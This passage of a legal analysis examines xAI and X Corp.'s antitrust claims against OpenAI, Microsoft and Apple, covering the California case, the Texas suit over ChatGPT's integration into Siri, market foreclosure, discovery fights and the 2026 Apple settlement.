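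Section 7 can apply without a full takeover, so the theory is easier to win in the United States than in Britain. The British competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger because Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but did not control it. However, Microsoft's influence alone does not show that customers lost a choice.

Other parts of Count 14 look weaker. The plaintiffs treat OpenAI's use of Microsoft's computing power as an acquisition of Microsoft's assets. They also challenge transfers between OpenAI's nonprofit and its own for-profit companies.

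The monopoly claim depends on the nearly 70 percent share, which would be substantial but not overwhelming by Judge Hand's rule of thumb. The larger problem is that this share combines two companies, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield* (1995) that one firm alone must have the power to control the market. xAI could argue that OpenAI and Microsoft act as a single firm, but that would conflict with its section 8 claim, which requires them to be separate competitors. It could instead rely on a conspiracy to monopolize, but it would then have to prove an agreement.

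California law on low pricing is more favorable to xAI than federal law. Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a plaintiff who challenges low prices must show that the prices were below cost and that the seller was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. California's Unfair Practices Act doesn't require proof of likely recovery, but it does require proof that the seller's purpose was to injure competitors or destroy competition. A young company may sell at a loss just to attract users, so xAI would need evidence of what OpenAI and Microsoft intended.

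A few of the other allegations are hard to recognize as antitrust claims. The plaintiffs complain that the defendants paid AI researchers too much and that OpenAI broke its promises to Musk.

### Who loses from the exclusive deals?

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI had to buy its computing power from Microsoft and that Microsoft could not deal in the AI of OpenAI's competitors. The first restriction could hurt other cloud companies, as well as OpenAI and its customers if Microsoft supplied too little. It is harder to see how it hurts xAI, because a competitor short of computing power is easier to beat. If OpenAI instead got plenty of cheap computing power, xAI faced a stronger competitor, which is not an antitrust injury under *Brunswick*.

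The second restriction could hurt xAI directly by keeping Grok off Microsoft's cloud, but on May 19, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would offer Grok to its cloud customers. The plaintiffs filed the current complaint three days later, repeating the allegation from November 2024. The companies have also loosened the other restriction. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up full exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity, and in October it gave up that right. An injunction against these terms would now achieve little, so the plaintiffs are left mainly with a claim for past losses.

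ChatGPT subscribers have also challenged the computing deal in a proposed class action. The *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation complaint* alleges that Microsoft used its control over computing power to limit the output of OpenAI, a direct competitor, which inflated ChatGPT's prices. The subscribers say that during a price war in February 2025, ChatGPT's prices per token (the unit of text that a language model processes) reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors.

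xAI says that OpenAI sells its AI too cheaply, while the subscribers say that ChatGPT costs too much. Both could be right about different products or periods, but the same evidence is unlikely to help both. The subscribers do have one clear advantage over xAI, because paying too much as a result of reduced competition is a standard antitrust injury.

The ChatGPT subscribers face a difficulty because they bought from OpenAI but are suing Microsoft. Miller (2026) reported in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* that Microsoft called their injury indirect and speculative at a hearing in April 2026. In September, Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed the antitrust claim but, as Law360 reported, refused to send the case to arbitration. His decision does not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, and a ruling about customers might not apply to a competitor.

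### The California case since April 2025

On April 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers paused the antitrust claims indefinitely and set a trial on the charity dispute for March 2026, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. In January 2026 she refused to throw out the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

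Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial began in late April, so the fraud claim that The Verge had listed never reached the jury. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two of the 26 claims in the November 2024 complaint for trial. Neither was an antitrust claim, but Musk and xAI had not dropped the antitrust claims.

On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not decide the antitrust claims, which have their own time limit. Lateness should be much less of a problem for those claims, since xAI did not exist until 2023 and joined the case in 2024.

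Musk's lawyers were already preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust that day, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*. The trial had not helped them, because witnesses testified at length about how intensely AI companies compete. The judge said one takeaway was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

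If she still thinks so, xAI will have a hard time proving a monopoly or showing that the exclusive deals or Microsoft's investment harmed competition. The remark would matter less to a per se boycott claim. It was a comment on testimony about other claims, not a finding about a relevant market.

On July 1 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. According to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), the talks cover the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". A mediator can help the parties settle but cannot impose a result. By July 10 Musk had also won the order that could lead to a hearing on those claims, though Swift and Wilts saw Microsoft's defense at the trial as another reason for doubt.

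## The claim against Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT on the iPhone

The Texas case is about access to users, unlike the California case, which is mostly about access to money and computing power. X Corp. and xAI say that making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone protects Apple's monopoly in smartphones and OpenAI's monopoly in chatbots.

Apple and OpenAI announced the ChatGPT integration in June 2024, and Apple released it that December. When Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, gets a question it can't answer well, it offers to pass the question to ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also available in the phone's writing tools. An iPhone user who prefers Grok can install its app or open its website, but can't have Siri pass questions to Grok.

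### The alleged mechanism

The theory against OpenAI is about scale. Developers use people's prompts to improve their chatbots, and a better chatbot attracts more people, who write more prompts. Musk's side says the iPhone gives OpenAI exclusive access to billions of prompts, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025). Under this theory, rivals who can't reach those users fall further behind.

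The plaintiffs say Apple's motive is fear of "super apps", which combine messaging, payments, shopping and other services, as WeChat does in China. Someone who does nearly everything inside one such app can switch to a cheaper phone and lose little. A capable chatbot could have the same effect, and Musk wants X to become a super app with Grok inside it. On this theory, Apple keeps Grok small to hold back apps that could make phones interchangeable.

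*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) is a good precedent for this kind of claim. An appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected Windows by obstructing the Netscape browser. Programs written for a browser could run on any computer, so Netscape threatened to make Windows less important even though it did not make an operating system.

The plaintiffs also allege that Apple favors ChatGPT in the App Store. Musk had complained that Apple never put Grok on its "Must Have" list, where ChatGPT often appeared. Apple's editors choose the apps on that list, while the download charts depend largely on what people install. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek topped the US free chart in January 2025, a month after Apple added ChatGPT to Siri, so OpenAI's rivals could evidently still reach the top of the charts. That doesn't show that the editors were impartial, but appearing on their list is a much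 smaller advantage than being built into Siri.

Limits on what OpenAI can store weaken the main theory, because OpenAI can't train on prompts it doesn't keep. When Apple announced the integration, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT without connecting an account. OpenAI can keep requests from people who connect one, so the number of connected accounts matters much more than the number of iPhones.

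The other difficulty is Apple's motive. If Apple feared that chatbots would make the iPhone replaceable, it is strange that it built the most popular one into Siri. OpenAI also agreed in May 2025 to buy io, a company co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, to build its own devices. The plaintiffs can answer that Apple controls what ChatGPT does inside Siri and could not control an independent super app, but they would need internal documents to show that Apple reasoned this way.

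### The claimed markets and shares

The plaintiffs propose two US markets, smartphones and generative AI chatbots. They put Apple's share of smartphones at 65 percent and ChatGPT's share of chatbots at 80 percent or more. They challenge Apple's agreement with OpenAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act and allege monopolization, attempted monopolization and conspiracy to monopolize under section 2. They also sue under Texas antitrust law, and they want an injunction and billions of dollars in damages.

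The figure for Apple's smartphone market share is low for a monopoly claim in this court. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Fort Worth, observed in *Exxon v. Berwick Bay* (1984) that courts rarely find monopolization when the share is below 70 percent. A claim of attempted monopolization can succeed with less. It is also unclear whether xAI suffered an antitrust injury in the smartphone market, since it doesn't make smartphones and isn't suing as a buyer of them. It would have to argue, as Netscape could have against Microsoft, that Apple protected its monopoly by harming xAI.

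The chatbot figure is stronger, but it is higher than the nearly 70 percent that xAI alleges in California for OpenAI and Microsoft combined. Both numbers can be right because the California market covers all generative AI. OpenAI's lawyers will still ask why xAI needs a different market definition in each court.

### Exclusive dealing and foreclosure

Exclusive dealing is common and often useful. A manufacturer may be more willing to train a dealer's staff, for example, if the dealer won't use the training to sell a competitor's products. Courts therefore apply the rule of reason, and the outcome depends heavily on foreclosure, meaning how much of the market the arrangement closes to competitors.

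The leading case is *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. The lower courts measured the contract against coal use in Florida and found it illegal. The Supreme Court measured it against the output of all the mines that could have supplied the plant. By that measure, the contract covered less than 1 percent of the market, and the Court upheld it.

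Courts apply no fixed threshold, but they seldom worry about foreclosure below roughly 30 or 40 percent of the market. They also consider how long the arrangement lasts, how easily the parties can end it, and whether competitors have other ways to reach customers.

The iPhone raises the same measurement problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that Americans send chatbots 400 million prompts a day. Of these, 100 million come from iPhones, including 10 million that Siri passes to ChatGPT. Siri handles another 190 million requests a day by itself. The last column below counts all 200 million Siri requests as prompts that a chatbot could have answered.

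| Market chosen (hypothetical figures) | Foreclosure if only prompts passed to ChatGPT count | Foreclosure if every Siri request counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts through Siri | 10 of 10 million: 100% | 200 of 200 million: 100% |
| All chatbot use on iPhones | 10 of 100 million: 10% | 200 of 290 million: 69% |
| All chatbot use | 10 of 400 million: 2.5% | 200 of 590 million: 34% |

xAI would lose in the bottom row of the middle column and might have a case in the bottom row of the last one, although nothing about the phones has changed. Apple said in 2024 that Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day worldwide, which makes the broader count tempting for a plaintiff. But many of those requests set a timer or call somebody's mother, and no chatbot developer loses much by missing them. The fair count is probably the requests that Siri would have passed to Grok if it could.

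The top row is not a realistic market either. In *Apani Southwest v. Coca-Cola* (2002), a bottled water company challenged Coca-Cola's exclusive contract with the city of Lubbock, Texas. Apani defined the market as 27 city-owned buildings, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of its suit because people could buy water elsewhere. Siri is likewise only one of many ways to reach a chatbot. The plaintiffs avoid this mistake by claiming the whole chatbot market, but they must then show substantial foreclosure in that market.

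The plaintiffs' best modern precedent is the government's case over Google search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google's contracts with Apple and others, which made it the default search engine, foreclosed about half of US general search queries. People could switch to another search engine in a few taps, but most never did. The judge also accepted that Google's rivals lacked the scale to improve, which is similar to xAI's argument about prompts.

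That ruling means Apple and OpenAI can't win merely by pointing out Grok is in the App Store. Still, Google's contracts captured nearly everything people typed into the iPhone's browser, and Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 for this. ChatGPT gets only the requests Siri can't handle, and when Apple introduced the system, it asked users for permission first. Many people also choose to install a chatbot themselves, which they rarely did with search engines.

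### Did the agreement exclude anyone?

Apple's main defense, which it made in court, is that its agreement with OpenAI is "expressly not exclusive" and that it had said publicly that it intended to add other chatbots, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs' materials contradicted their claim of an exclusive deal, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025).

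Apple also says it may choose one partner before others. According to heise online's *Competition at the top of the charts*, Apple argues that the plaintiffs' theory would have barred it from working with OpenAI unless it took on every other chatbot at the same time, regardless of quality, privacy or technical feasibility. The law generally supports Apple on the choice of partners. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court has recognized a company's right to choose its business partners, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. But that right covers a company's own decision to turn Grok down, and does not necessarily cover an agreement with OpenAI to do so.

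xAI opposed dismissal in October 2025, arguing that Apple and OpenAI were trying to preserve their respective monopolies. On exclusivity, its answer was that what happened mattered more than what the contract said: ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone, and Apple had turned others down. In its reply brief Apple said that this conceded the point, since xAI could identify no exclusivity agreement and "no court that has ever accepted this theory", as MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025) quotes it.

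Under *Tampa Electric*, courts judge a contract by its "practical effect" rather than its label. In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), an appeals court ruled against contracts that never required truck makers to buy only from Eaton. But those contracts tied rebates and other benefits to very high purchase targets, and Eaton could cancel some of the contracts if a customer missed its target. xAI needs to show something similar, such as a payment that Apple would lose by adding Grok or an understanding that Apple would wait to add it. Otherwise, xAI can show only that Apple decided not to work with it, which Apple could have done alone.

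Apple's dealings with Google support the defense. MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) linked Apple's statement about future partners to reports that it was working to bring Google's Gemini to Siri. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own AI models on Gemini, including those for a new version of Siri. This agreement with OpenAI's largest competitor makes it hard to believe that OpenAI had bound Apple to shut out its competitors.

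The Google agreement doesn't settle the matter, though. Google supplies technology that Apple offers under its own name, which is different from letting users send questions to a competing chatbot. Apple also announced the deal five months after the suit began, and courts tend to discount conduct that a defendant may have adopted because of a lawsuit. A contract with Google also doesn't help a smaller developer that lacks users. Musk called the deal an "unreasonable concentration of power for Google".

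If Apple opened Siri to Grok and other chatbots on the same terms as ChatGPT, there would be little left for a court to order by injunction, and xAI would find it harder to argue that rivals had fallen permanently behind. xAI could still seek damages for the period from December 2024 until the change, but the shorter that period, the less it could plausibly have lost.

### Why the judge let the case continue

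On November 13, 2025, Judge Pittman refused to dismiss the suit. The order, which 9to5Mac published, contains almost no reasoning. He said the order was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider factual disputes later, as Scarcella reported for Reuters. He also told both sides to file further arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

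We therefore can't tell from the order whether he accepts xAI's idea of exclusivity without an exclusive contract, or its market definitions. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al* reports that he suggested it might be best to resolve the suit without a jury, which points toward summary judgment rather than a trial.

A month earlier, the judge had kept the case in Fort Worth and told the companies that they should move their headquarters there if they liked litigating in the city so much. The plaintiffs had stressed how quickly the court handles cases.

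### The fight over evidence

By late January 2026, the case was less than five months old and its docket had more than 135 entries. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray, who handled many of the disputes over evidence, called them "countless" in an *Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026).

That order concerned OpenAI's source code. xAI said it needed the code to show that Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone, in case the defendants claimed this was technically infeasible. OpenAI had already produced documents describing how its software connects to Apple's. It also offered to agree that neither side would use source code as evidence, or to give up any infeasibility arguments that relied on the code. Judge Ray refused xAI's request because the code was irrelevant and xAI had not first tried to get the information in less intrusive ways. This seems right, since whether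 an iPhone can send a question to Grok depends on the connection between them, and a competitor has obvious other uses for OpenAI's code.

In February OpenAI made a more serious accusation, telling the court that xAI was systematically destroying evidence by using messaging apps that delete messages automatically (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI relied on a sworn statement from a former xAI chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on the messaging app Signal, and that Musk set his messages to them, on Signal and on X's chat service, to disappear within a week. The subjects included how Grok performed against OpenAI's products. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in California.

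The witness now works for OpenAI, so a court should treat his account with some care, but he described his messages with Musk in detail. If the lost messages showed that xAI's executives privately thought Grok was losing because it was worse than ChatGPT, they would undermine the claim that Apple's deal caused the loss.

OpenAI says the duty to preserve messages began as early as June 10, 2024, when Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies over the deal. That date is debatable, since threatening to ban devices doesn't necessarily mean he was planning a lawsuit. xAI would have a harder time explaining any failure to preserve messages in the summer of 2025. If a judge finds that a party meant to deprive its opponent of electronic evidence, the federal rules allow the judge to tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

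xAI had complaints of its own. In April 2026 it said that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its requests for documents. In May the court refused to make Apple search the files of its chief executive, Tim Cook, but let xAI have those of its head of software, according to Law360. Then Judge Pittman upheld a ruling that Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX were open to discovery, as reported in MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk's attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026).

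### The settlement with Apple

On September 14, 2026, five weeks before the case was due on the trial calendar, the plaintiffs announced that they had settled with Apple (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*).

OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the settlement's confidential terms, saying they might undermine the claims it still faced (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Judge Pittman ordered SpaceXAI and Apple to give him a copy to read privately (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then refused OpenAI's request, and Law360 reports that the court found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* reported the refusal on September 18, 2026.

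OpenAI had good reasons to ask. If Apple had promised to build Grok into the iPhone, xAI would have less need for an injunction and find it harder to claim lasting harm. If Apple had promised to help xAI with evidence, OpenAI could use that to question the reliability of Apple's witnesses. The judge's finding may mean that the agreement contains no such promises, or that he thought they were irrelevant to whether the 2024 deal was legal.

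Because *Texas Industries* rules out contribution, OpenAI could have to pay the whole tripled award by itself, minus what Apple has paid to settle the same claim. Appeals courts in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957) and *Burlington Industries v. Milliken* (1982) held that a court triples the damages before subtracting the settlement.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Apple paid $200 million and a jury later found that the conspiracy had cost xAI $1 billion:

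- The court triples the loss to $3 billion.
- It subtracts Apple's $200 million.
- OpenAI owes $2.8 billion plus xAI's legal fees, and can't ask Apple for any of it.

If the court subtracted the settlement before tripling, OpenAI would owe $2.4 billion. Subtracting it after tripling gives xAI $400 million more in this example. That order makes a small settlement with one defendant much less risky for a plaintiff and puts pressure on the last defendant to settle. If Apple gave xAI something other than money, OpenAI might get no credit, or might have to argue about what the concession was worth.

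A court needs the amount only if xAI wins damages, so OpenAI should be able to ask again after a verdict despite the September refusal. But OpenAI has to decide whether to settle without knowing how much of a judgment Apple has already covered.

### The case against OpenAI

The judge had put the case on a four-week trial docket beginning October 19, 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). This made the case eligible for trial in that period but didn't guarantee one. By early December there had been no reports of a trial, a summary judgment ruling or a settlement with OpenAI, so the remaining claims appear to be undecided.

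A plaintiff can sue one member of an alleged conspiracy without the others, but it still has to prove the agreement, so Apple's departure doesn't excuse xAI from proving what Apple did. Apple holds much of the evidence about why it chose ChatGPT and turned down other chatbots, and it now has little reason to help either side. It is in a separate legal fight with OpenAI over trade secrets. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed information and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination. But Apple can hardly testify that it had promised to exclude OpenAI's rivals without contradicting what it told the court in 2025.
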